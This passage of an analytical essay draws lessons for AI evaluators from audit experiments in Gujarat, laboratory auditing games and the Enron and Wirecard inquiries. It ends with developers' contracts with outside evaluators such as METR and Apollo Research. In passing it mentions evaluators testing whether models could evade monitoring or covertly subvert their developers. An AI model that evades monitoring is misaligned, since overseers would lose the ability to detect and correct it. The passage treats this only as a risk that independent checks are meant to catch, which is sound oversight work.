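- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

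Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of control plants without telling the auditors in advance. These visits showed how badly the old system worked. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Among control auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with only 19% of the rechecks. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the rechecks found 59% over it.

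The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit but the rechecks didn't, which suggests fraud. Honest readings could also bunch there if plants cleaned up only as much as the law requires, or if regulators set limits that most plants could just meet, but then the rechecks would have bunched in the same place. The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who skips the measurement has no reason to make up a very low figure when one just under the limit attracts no attention.

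The new rules removed most of the false reporting:

| | Control plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks of particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and rechecks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

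A standard deviation here measures how widely the rechecked readings varied. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30. A gap of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the limit.

The reform worked at least partly by changing how individual firms reported, not only by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Across the two years, firms working under both sets reported pollution 0.13 standard deviations higher at plants under the new rules than at control plants. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings with the rechecks and found an improvement of a similar size, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

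About six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at control plants. Most of the drop was in wastewater, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits did not clearly rise, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above the limits to begin with. The size of the drop depends on a few extremely dirty control plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

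The most polluting plants risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. AI evaluators usually don't report to anyone who has comparable powers and routinely acts on their findings, so making their reports more honest might change developers' behaviour less.

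The new rules didn't clearly change the share of plants that filed no audit report. This was around three in ten in each group, although the regulator could close a plant for not filing. All the reports were due on a fixed date, so the experiment can't show whether better incentives make assessors disclose concerns sooner.

The study's results convinced the regulator to adopt random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks as policy. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for the study, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015.

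### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, since 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. An auditor with higher pay but no rechecks could go on inventing figures. Rechecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment would help little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

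The bonus began in the second year, after the other three parts of the new rules. When it began, pollution readings at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. Readings were already higher than at control plants at the start of the first year, so the other three parts seem to have had some effect without the bonus.

But eligibility for the bonus was not randomized, because every auditor working under the new rules became eligible at the same time. The researchers had also just scored each auditor's first-year readings to show how the formula worked, so auditors may have reacted to learning their scores as well as to the money. The mix of audit firms also changed between the years. The control group had no rechecks until late in the second year, so the evidence for the jump is an increase in the pollution auditors reported, not a direct measure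 of their accuracy. In the late rechecks, auditors under the new rules were still reporting slightly too little pollution on average, so the bonus is unlikely to have led them to exaggerate.

The size of the jump depends on what would have happened without the bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling by about 0.22 standard deviations a year relative to the control group, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to plants polluting less. At that rate it would have fallen by 0.44 standard deviations over two years, about twice the drop in actual pollution that the final survey measured. Both estimates are imprecise, but the difference may mean that auditors were becoming lenient again during the first year, when they faced rechecks but no stated penalty for failing them, in which case the bonus worked partly by stopping that trend.

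The effect of the bonus also can't be used to work out what rechecks achieve alone, because auditors earned the bonus by matching the rechecks. The false-reporting figures in the table come from the end of the second year, when all four parts were in force, so a reform without the bonus might reduce false reporting less. One piece of evidence suggests that rechecks have an effect of their own. Once the colleges began visiting control plants, auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked there became more accurate at other control plants, even though these rechecks didn't affect their pay.

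*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report by the same researchers, describes a second experiment that ran alongside the first. The researchers sent retired officials to inspect randomly chosen plants, which raised inspections from about two a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution didn't fall significantly. The estimated drop of 0.1 standard deviations is too uncertain to show that the extra inspections had no effect, or a smaller effect than honest audits. The results do suggest that collecting more evidence isn't enough if punishment remains unlikely.

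### When nobody can take a true reading

The rechecks worked because pollution is a physical quantity that a second person can measure. Some findings about AI can also be checked this way. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks, another team can run the same tasks, provided the developer keeps that version of the model available. Random rechecks could catch an evaluator who skipped tests or misreported the results, as happened in much of the false reporting in Gujarat.

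They would be less useful for the judgments that matter most, such as whether a model could evade its developer's monitoring. A second evaluator can only offer another opinion, and paying evaluators to agree could make them less candid. Suppose 10% of models have a serious flaw, and each evaluator's evidence is independently right 80% of the time. An evaluator who finds signs of a flaw should put its probability at 31%, which is high enough to be worth reporting. But there is only a 38% chance that a second evaluator will also find signs of it, so if the bonus depends on matching the second evaluator, the first does better by reporting nothing. The bonus would create the same incentive to agree that reputation creates in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

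Random assignment doesn't require a true reading, and there is some evidence that it helps in ordinary financial auditing. Italian mayors appointed the auditors of their own towns' accounts until a 2011 reform phased in random assignment. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that towns under the new system ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The gains were largest where auditors had been most likely to serve the mayor's interests. The study was not a controlled experiment, and it measured the towns' finances rather than the honesty of the auditors' reports, but it comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to testing random assignment alone.

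The Italian gains were also larger where auditors had more expertise, so Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off between independence and knowledge. An auditor picked by lottery has fewer ties to the client but may know less about it. Duflo and colleagues recommend longer assignments where an assessor needs time to learn a client's affairs. This would apply to an evaluator learning a developer's internal systems. Requiring companies to rotate auditors can also make the auditors less skeptical, as it did in a laboratory experiment described by the Isenberg School of Management.

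Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool would copy only part of the Gujarat package. A pool removes the developer's control over the fee, but if the developer still picks the evaluator, evaluators known for leniency will get more work.

### A laboratory game about going-concern opinions

An auditor's going-concern warning can cause the company failure it warns of, whereas reporting pollution doesn't make the pollution worse. Researchers can't ethically vary how much harm a going-concern warning does to real companies, but they can in laboratory experiments, where the companies are fictional.

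*Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going‐Concern Decisions* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 1997) first models a client that can escape a warning by switching auditors. It predicts that auditors warn less when the threat of dismissal is more credible and when a warning contributes more to the client's failure. It also predicts that clients switch more when a warning is more harmful and when a second auditor is more likely to disagree with the first.

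An example with invented numbers shows why. A company is worth 100 to its owners if it survives, and changing auditors costs them 5. There is a 40% chance that a new auditor would give a clean opinion. If a warning has no effect on survival, the owners gain nothing by switching. If it raises the chance of failure by 20 percentage points, a 40% chance of avoiding that increase is worth 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8, which is more than the cost of switching, so they switch. Switching is worthwhile whenever the warning adds more than 12.5 points to the chance of failure. If the evidence is so unclear that a new auditor would give a clean opinion 60% of the time, this threshold falls to about 8 points. An auditor who understands this knows it is most likely to lose the client when it gives a harmful warning based on unclear evidence.

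In *Going-concern judgments*, the same three researchers (Tucker, Matsumura and Subramanyam, 2003) then had people play the game. A participant playing the auditor told the client how likely the business was to survive and which opinion the auditor intended to give. The client could then keep the auditor or switch. The researchers varied whether a warning could cause the failure it predicted, and how accurate the auditor's forecast was.

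When warnings could be self-fulfilling, auditors gave fewer of them and clients switched more often, as the model predicted. Both effects were stronger when the audit evidence was a poor guide to survival. However, several participants did not follow the model and instead stuck to a single strategy that looked more like avoiding losses, seeking risk or trying to beat the other player.

The model implied that auditors with less accurate forecasts would give more clean opinions, but they didn't. Instead, their clients switched auditors more often. If AI evaluators behave similarly, uncertain evidence may not discourage them from warning as much as theory suggests, but it may make developers more willing to look for another evaluator. This could matter more for AI than the main result, because evidence about AI risk is often uncertain and few warnings about AI are self-fulfilling.

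The game supports the idea that fear of causing a failure can keep an auditor quiet. Audit records had given only suggestive evidence of this. The game doesn't separate concern for the client from concern about losing the client, because a more harmful warning also gives the client more reason to leave. It also can't show how often real auditors hold back, because the researchers chose how much harm a warning would do.

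### Being chosen and being paid

Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, tested whether it matters more that the assessed company chooses the assessor or that it pays the fee. Buyers such as clothing brands rely on social audits to check, among other things, whether a supplier treats its workers properly.

In one experiment, each group had two auditors and two firms. A firm could be good or bad, and the auditor saw imperfect evidence before reporting which it was. Firms earned more from a good report, while a nonprofit earned more from an accurate one. In the first version, the firm neither chose nor paid its auditor. In the second, it paid an auditor whom the computer had picked at random. In the third, one of the two firms looked at the auditors' past reports, chose the auditor it preferred and paid the fee, and the other firm got the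 remaining auditor.

In Pensamiento and Valdés's first study, being chosen saved an auditor 50 tokens in costs, according to their online appendix. If the other auditor always called firms good, doing the same would raise an auditor's chance of being chosen in the next round from zero to one half, so leniency was worth 25 tokens on average. A wrong report carried a 5% chance of a 25-token penalty, or 1.25 tokens on average. When firms chose their auditors, an auditor who cared only about money would therefore have called every firm good, whatever the evidence showed.

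Auditors gave good reports 74% of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60% when it only paid them, and 64% when it did neither. Being chosen by the firm made auditors more lenient, but payment alone didn't. In a second study, which halved the saving to 25 tokens, the corresponding overall rates were 69%, 64% and 62%, and differences that small could be due to chance. The effect was clearer when the evidence suggested that the firm was bad. Auditors then gave it a good report 42% of the time if firms chose their auditors, and about 20% of the time otherwise.

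Even so, most auditors in the second study reported bad news about a firm that was probably bad, although doing so was against their financial interest. In the first study, firms noticed which auditors were lenient. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time got the better-paying match 65% of the time, compared with 34–42% for stricter auditors.

Auditors in the experiment also reported what they really believed. Those whom firms could choose were no more likely than the others to think the firm was good, so they weren't fooling themselves about the evidence. Pensamiento and Valdés think a sense of obligation explains part of the leniency, because it was concentrated among auditors whom a firm had just chosen and those who said they felt obliged to it. The leniency of the chosen auditors is weak evidence for this, because firms preferred lenient auditors, so those they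 chose would have been more lenient even if nobody felt obliged.

These results suggest that the choice of evaluator matters more than the fee. However, firms in this experiment had to pay the full fee whatever the evaluator reported, so payment may not be harmless when a client can delay it, cut the fee or offer other business. The participants were also about 20 years old on average and had no auditing careers to protect. Real auditors might be more careful about their reputations or more anxious to keep clients.

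### Waiting for a peer to warn first

Other laboratory studies also varied who hires the auditor. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) moved the power to hire and fire auditors from managers to investors. In *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018) compared hiring by a manager with hiring by an independent third party.

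None of these experiments tests whether professional assessors wait for a peer to warn first. In Gujarat, each plant had one auditor at a time. In the going-concern game, a second auditor mattered only as someone the client could turn to. The case for herding among assessors therefore still rests mainly on economic models and rating and audit records.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether auditors respond to a peer's warning because they learn from it or because they want someone to share the blame. Researchers could give experienced auditors the same file on a struggling company and tell a random third that another auditor had warned about it, another third that the auditor had given a clean opinion, and the rest nothing. They could also vary whether the other auditor had seen the same file. If auditors learn from their peers, a warning based on different evidence should influence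 them more. If they want to share the blame, it should matter more whether the people judging them will know about the other warning. AI evaluators could do the same exercise with records of a model's behaviour, although there may be too few evaluators for a clear result.

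## What official inquiries found at Enron and Wirecard

A rating agency's public record contains only the decisions it announced. In the fall of 2001, Moody's announced three downgrades of the American energy company Enron. Testimony to the US Senate later revealed another, which Moody's had decided on and described to Enron but then withheld. The inquiries into Enron and the German payments company Wirecard are useful mainly as evidence of what assessors knew and why they held back.

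### Enron's last seven weeks

Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had been hiding debts and losses, partly through partnerships that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran. Since March 2000, all three big credit rating agencies had rated it BBB+ or the equivalent, two notches above the bottom of investment grade.

The timeline below draws on the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' staff report *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) and the transcript of the committee's hearing on March 20, 2002. It also uses written evidence from a manager at each rating agency, *Testimony of John Diaz* (2002) for Moody's and *Testimony of Ronald M. Barone* (2002) for S&P. The timeline converts Moody's ratings to S&P's scale.

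| Date in 2001 | Events at Enron | What the agencies did |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Enron privately tells Moody's and S&P about coming losses | No public action |
| October 16 | Enron announces a $618 million quarterly loss and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity | Moody's puts the rating on review |
| October 17–24 | The press reports on Fastow's partnerships, the securities regulator starts an inquiry and Fastow leaves | No public action |
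| October 25 | Enron is using up its bank credit lines | S&P issues a negative outlook and Fitch a negative watch |
| October 29 to November 5 | Investors and trading partners lose confidence | Moody's cuts to BBB, then S&P to BBB, then Fitch to BBB- |
| November 8 | Enron corrects more than four years of earnings | Moody's decides to cut to BB, tells Enron, then withholds the announcement |
| November 9 | Enron and its rival Dynegy announce a merger | Moody's and S&P cut to BBB- |
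| November 19–21 | Enron reveals that S&P's latest downgrade has made a $690 million debt due | S&P keeps its rating; Fitch calls Enron's position "untenable" without the merger |
| November 28 | The merger falls apart | All three cut to speculative grade |

Moody's gave its first early warning about Enron 47 days before the bankruptcy, and all three agencies had given one by October 25. However, as critics often point out, the agencies kept Enron's long-term ratings at investment grade until four days before it failed. The Senate staff left Moody's October 16 review out of their chronology and concluded that the agencies acted only when Enron ran short of cash. Diaz's account of that review is probably right, because the title of Moody's October 29 announcement refers to keeping the ratings under review.

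These warnings still came late. Moody's and S&P had known about the losses for at least a few days but said nothing publicly until Enron did.

The same-day downgrades on November 28 are weak evidence of herding. All three agencies had made their ratings depend on the same merger, so its collapse gave each of them a reason to act immediately.

### Would an earlier downgrade have destroyed Enron?

The agencies' main defence of their November ratings is that Dynegy was about to rescue Enron. The deal included $1.5 billion from ChevronTexaco, a large shareholder in Dynegy, and $1 billion in bank loans. Under the terms Moody's first saw, Dynegy and the banks could walk away if Enron's rating fell to speculative grade.

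Such a downgrade could also have made other debts due. Investors in one trust could demand $2.4 billion if Enron's share price fell below a set level and its rating fell to speculative grade. According to Senator Carl Levin, the share price had already fallen below that level in May. Jonathan Macey, a law professor who testified at the hearing, called this a "chicken-game problem". If a company's contracts mean that a downgrade would make it collapse, it can dare the agencies to downgrade it and be responsible for the collapse.

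Moody's was initially willing to take that responsibility. Diaz testified that its rating committee understood the consequences when it decided to cut Enron to BB. But when Moody's told Enron of the decision on November 8, Enron replied that the merger terms were about to improve. The banks then promised $500 million in equity, and the parties removed the clauses that let Dynegy and the banks withdraw after a downgrade. Moody's cut Enron only to BBB-.

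This episode closely resembles the bargain that Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits described, in which a company fixes problems to avoid a downgrade. It also weakens the claim that a downgrade had to destroy the merger, because the parties could remove the clauses that would have caused this. However, Enron's other debts still contained clauses triggered by a downgrade, and its trading partners could still demand more collateral.

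Executives at Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase, which were financing the merger, also contacted Moody's about the planned downgrade. Moody's chief executive told Citigroup he didn't get involved in ratings and referred the matter to a colleague. Diaz said Moody's changed its decision because of the new terms, not the calls. This is plausible because the terms changed substantially, but the inquiry couldn't establish what Moody's would have done without the calls.

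Diaz told Senator Robert Bennett that keeping Enron at investment grade depended on three judgments: that the merger would go through, that the new money would keep Enron alive, and that the combined company would deserve an investment-grade rating. If each judgment was 80% likely to be right and they were independent, the chance that all three were right would be 51%. At 90% each, it would be 73%. The three were probably linked, which would raise these figures.

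Macey objected that investors needed to know what would happen if the merger failed, but the agencies did tell them. S&P said on November 9 that Enron's investment-grade rating depended on the merger, and Fitch said that without the merger it would expect to cut Enron to a highly speculative rating. Moody's lowered its rating of Enron's short-term debt to speculative grade. Anyone who read the announcements had a clear warning, while the long-term ratings, whose downgrade would have triggered the contracts, stayed at investment grade. This was a reasonable way to warn investors without causing the failure, though it did little for those who looked only at the long-term rating.

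A downgrade to BB on November 8 might have brought the bankruptcy forward by about three weeks. The delay didn't save Enron, but Moody's couldn't have known that then. The agencies learned of the merger only around November 5, so it can't excuse what they did before November.

### What the agencies knew and what they failed to ask

Fees probably don't explain the agencies' slowness. Enron supplied less than a quarter of 1% of Moody's revenue in 2001, or at most about $2 million. The Senate staff instead blamed a lack of diligence and accountability. For most of Enron's history, the agencies disclosed no serious concern because they had failed to form one.

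S&P's analysts hadn't read Enron's proxy statement, a yearly document for shareholders that named Fastow as the general partner of one of the partnerships. Analysts at Moody's and Fitch admitted they hadn't fully understood a footnote about such deals in Enron's accounts. Enron also refused to show how much its trading business earned, information that Moody's chief credit officer called "fundamental" to judging its credit. All three agencies could have threatened to withdraw their ratings, but none did.

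Barone defended S&P by arguing that this was "a fraud problem" and not a ratings problem. S&P had no power to compel disclosure and relied on audited accounts. Enron had given the agencies a "kitchen sink" presentation that supposedly listed all its obligations but left out several partnerships. It had also recorded almost $4 billion of loans as financial hedges. Barone added that S&P had repeatedly refused to raise Enron to an A rating, and had added $2 billion to $4 billion to Enron's reported debt when calculating the rating. Moody's, however, raised Enron's rating by one notch after the presentation.

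Better analysts would not necessarily have discovered the fraud at Enron. The proxy statement disclosed that Fastow ran a partnership, but not that Enron was using it to hide losses. The research firm Off Wall Street advised against Enron in May 2001 because Enron's trading profits were weakening, not because it had found fraud. By then a careful rating agency had grounds for hard questions and perhaps a negative outlook, but probably not for a speculative-grade rating.

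S&P's public comments are harder to defend. In late October, Enron's new managers told S&P that they didn't know whether there were more problems, although they would be surprised to find any. On a public call on November 2, Barone expressed "a great deal of confidence" that there would be no more surprises. This softened the warning S&P had given the day before, when it downgraded Enron and put it on CreditWatch. A Wall Street analyst told the committee that the agencies' confidence supported his recommendation to buy Enron's shares.

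S&P also knew about the contract that could make the $2.4 billion due, while ordinary shareholders probably didn't. Barone said disclosing it would have breached confidentiality. AI evaluators could face the same problem, because they may have to promise confidentiality to get the inside access that lets them discover a danger.

### Arthur Andersen's private doubts

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew more than the agencies that relied on its work. On February 6, 2001, its senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to an internal email about the meeting, Enron's accounting was aggressive and the company depended on completing deals to meet its financial targets. The partners also discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and his earnings from the partnerships (Fox News, 2015).

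Andersen privately warned Enron's board about "high-risk accounting", according to the Senate staff report. Auditors are supposed to raise concerns this way, but the board did little about them, and Andersen still approved the accounts.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting. At the February meeting, the partners estimated that the total could reach $100 million a year and discussed whether fees of that size might make the firm seem less independent (Los Angeles Times, 2002). According to CNN Money (2002), these potential fees were a primary consideration in the decision to keep Enron as a client, and the email also said that Andersen had suitable people and processes in place.

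Andersen replied that the email recorded a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. Andersen's chief executive told NBC that Enron brought in "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees" at a $10 billion firm, the business magazine CFO reported. That was true of the $52 million, although $100 million would have been a full 1%. But a client that provides a small share of a firm's income can still matter a great deal to the partners whose work depends on it.

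A special committee of Enron's board also criticized Andersen. Andrews (2002), the firm's global managing partner, dismissed the committee's report in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* as an attempt to shift blame from Enron's leaders, and said their poor business decisions had ruined the company. The board did have an interest in blaming its auditor, but the Senate staff, who had no such interest, also concluded that Andersen had failed in its duties. They noted that it had helped design some of the transactions it later audited.

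The email is strong evidence that the partners knew Enron was a risky client, but it doesn't prove that they knew of fraud. Large audit firms have many risky clients. To tell whether these doubts were unusual, an investigator would need notes from similar meetings about companies that turned out to be sound. Some of the evidence on Enron is also missing. Andersen fired its lead partner on the account for organizing the disposal of Enron documents after the securities regulator asked for information.

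### Wirecard and the second assessor

Wirecard processed card payments and belonged to the DAX, Germany's main share index. It reported large revenues from business that outside partners ran for it. EY audited its accounts. After Wirecard collapsed, the German parliament opened an inquiry that ran from October 2020 to June 2021, according to a research note by the Bundestag (2021). One party's dissent from the final report, the AfD's *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), is partisan but gives dates for the start and end of this sequence:

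- In April 2015, the *Financial Times* began a series of articles on irregularities in Wirecard's accounts.
- In early 2019, the newspaper published allegations about Wirecard's business in Singapore. Wirecard hired a law firm to investigate and corrected some figures in its 2018 accounts. EY had no objection to the corrections.
- In October 2019, Wirecard hired KPMG, another of the Big 4 accounting firms, to carry out a special audit.
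- On April 28, 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify key revenues from the partner business.
- On June 18, 2020, Wirecard admitted that EY had not found enough evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency that month.

KPMG's finding gave investors an early warning, 51 days before the public learned that EY couldn't confirm the cash. An experienced assessor had looked for evidence of the revenues and not found it. KPMG didn't establish that the revenues were false, and it had no power to approve or reject the annual accounts. An AI evaluator gives a similar warning when it calls a developer's safety claim unsupported.

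Wirecard itself hired KPMG, so the client-pays model didn't prevent a damaging finding. KPMG may have found it easier than EY to report one because it was doing a single investigation and had no earlier approvals to defend. EY's refusal to approve Wirecard's accounts cast doubt on those it had approved in previous years. An assessor that has repeatedly vouched for a company may therefore be slower to warn than a newcomer with the same evidence.

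The order of events doesn't show that KPMG's report changed EY's mind. EY had to complete its audit of the 2019 accounts anyway, and might have asked for the same evidence if KPMG had never been involved.

The inquiry's special investigator listed about 11 failures in EY's audits, according to Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*, which relied on a person familiar with the secret report. EY had depended on what Wirecard told it instead of getting evidence from neutral parties such as banks. The investigator also found that the reported partner revenue had never produced cash for Wirecard, and that EY should have checked the payment systems of two partners, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

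These criticisms depend less on hindsight than does the claim that EY should have believed the newspaper. In 2015 the articles were still allegations, but an auditor can ask a bank about a balance without knowing whether a fraud exists. AI evaluators often have no third party to ask. If a developer says that its monitoring caught every serious incident, the evaluator may have to rely on the developer's own logs because nobody outside the company holds a second copy.

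Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in EY's audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It took action against EY and five auditors, while cases against seven others ended because they gave up their licences. The regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", though it could renew existing contracts (Bloomberg Law, *EY Germany Handed Two-Year Ban After Wirecard Audit Failures*). The regulator's full findings, published in April 2024, described the violations as "grave" and "repeated", according to PYMNTS.

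EY blamed a sophisticated global fraud, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. It didn't challenge the regulator's decision in court, but said this didn't mean it agreed with the findings. A skilled fraud could explain why EY was deceived, but not why it relied so heavily on evidence from the company it was auditing.

The German evidence shows more about how EY missed the fraud than about whether anyone there suspected it and kept quiet. An EY witness told the Bundestag (2020) that, on legal advice, he couldn't testify about the firm's work for Wirecard. Even a parliamentary inquiry may therefore fail to establish why an assessor stayed silent.

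### Why two failures can't show how often silence was right

Suppose rating agencies delay downgrading 100 troubled companies that are each negotiating a rescue, and 80 are rescued and 20 fail. Inquiries examine only the failures, so they will find that waiting was a mistake in every case they examine. They would find the same if 20 were rescued and 80 failed, so they can't distinguish a sensible policy of waiting from a reckless one.

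The agencies argued that it was fairer to judge them on their whole record. Over fifteen years, 6.64% of the companies that S&P initially rated BBB defaulted, compared with 35.76% of those initially rated B. Even the senators who criticized the agencies accepted that the ratings were usually right.

But the Senate staff pointed out that most companies are honest, so an agency can usually be right by taking audited accounts at face value. A good average record is therefore weak evidence that the agency would catch a dishonest company. Enron alone also cannot show how often agencies miss such companies.

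The missing evidence is in the agencies' files on companies whose rescues succeeded. AI evaluators could avoid this gap by recording every warning they considered but didn't give, including those about systems that later caused no trouble.

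## What AI evaluators' contracts let them say

An AI evaluator with inside access often needs the developer's agreement to publish, whereas Moody's could have announced its planned downgrade of Enron without Enron's permission. The contract the evaluator signs before testing determines much of what it can say afterwards.

### From no right to publish to written approval

METR had no way to warn the public about any problems it found in its first tests of frontier models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, and ran a similar pilot with Anthropic's Claude. METR later explained that it worked under confidentiality agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody had formally agreed that its results would influence a release. It wrote the explanation because some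 people thought it was an auditor. Those terms no longer apply, but while they did, METR's silence about a model gave very little reassurance.

By late 2025, evaluators could publish if the developer approved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One lets an evaluator use its work in research papers if the use isn't commercial, the paper reveals nothing confidential and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's results from testing them and the terms of the contract.

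Suppose an evaluator under such terms tests an unreleased model in March and finds that it can evade monitoring. The finding is immediately confidential. If OpenAI releases the model in June, the evaluator can repeat the test on the public version and disclose the result, because another excerpt exempts results from public versions from confidentiality. But the warning would then come three months after the finding, when it could no longer change the release as it might have in March. If OpenAI only uses the model internally, there is no public version to test. The same excerpt also ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would probably be obsolete by then.

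The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's approval, so a slow reply could hold up a warning just as a refusal could. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and names several reports it has cleared, including ones by METR and Apollo Research. A check by people who know the system can also make a warning more accurate.

The cuts could be minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had cut from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and considered such a review reasonable for a report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight. This defence gets weaker as developers present evaluators as a check on developers' conduct, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

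METR and Redwood Research later got deeper access, under tighter terms, when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11, 2026. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and supplied their devices. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. METR had been able to tell readers what it cut from its GPT-5 report, but this time neither evaluator could independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

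### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks, who did not want to be named, as saying that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

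The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second idea would make an evaluator more dependent on its developer, because losing that developer would end all its embedded work.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

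These replies contradict Reuters' account less than they might seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI's denial described its position when it replied, not on October 5. OpenAI's published contracts had also required written approval since at least 2025, so asking for it again would have continued an existing practice.

Evaluators had set out their position in September, in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of minimum conditions. By the time of Reuters' report, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They called for evaluators to have control over their own findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. On October 14, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

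A joint list of conditions could reduce the first-mover problem. If only one evaluator insists on the right to publish, a developer can hire a more accommodating one, but it can't if they all insist. However, the list isn't binding, so an evaluator that insists on its conditions may still lose the work to one that doesn't.

### The terms in late 2026

Anthropic announced three tiers of access on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them:

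- **First tier.** Evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.
- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly.
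- **Third tier.** Evaluators have similar publication rights, with access much like an employee's. Only METR is in this tier, with a team of six.

OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. The table compares these terms with METR's terms at Anthropic. Where an agreement's own terms aren't public, the table uses OpenAI's general policies on redaction and payment.

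| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to publish | METR | METR, after redaction | Apollo, after redaction | Transluce, after redaction |
| What the developer may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information, including all results on internal-only models |
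| Whether the evaluator may disclose redactions | Yes, and may dispute them | Yes, if major | Yes, with their effect on its conclusions | Yes, if major |
| Access | Offices, company computers and internal tools | Records and versions of the model from one training run | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Selected models, alignment tests, results and staff |
| Subject and length | Risks, incidents and company practices | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Four claims about covert subversion, over four months | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks |
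| Funding | Donations | Donations | OpenAI offers payment | OpenAI offers payment |

METR sets its own priorities within the chosen reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. But OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but did not settle its scope.

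Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If that is right, an evaluator's financial interest in a developer's goodwill can be far larger than any fee.

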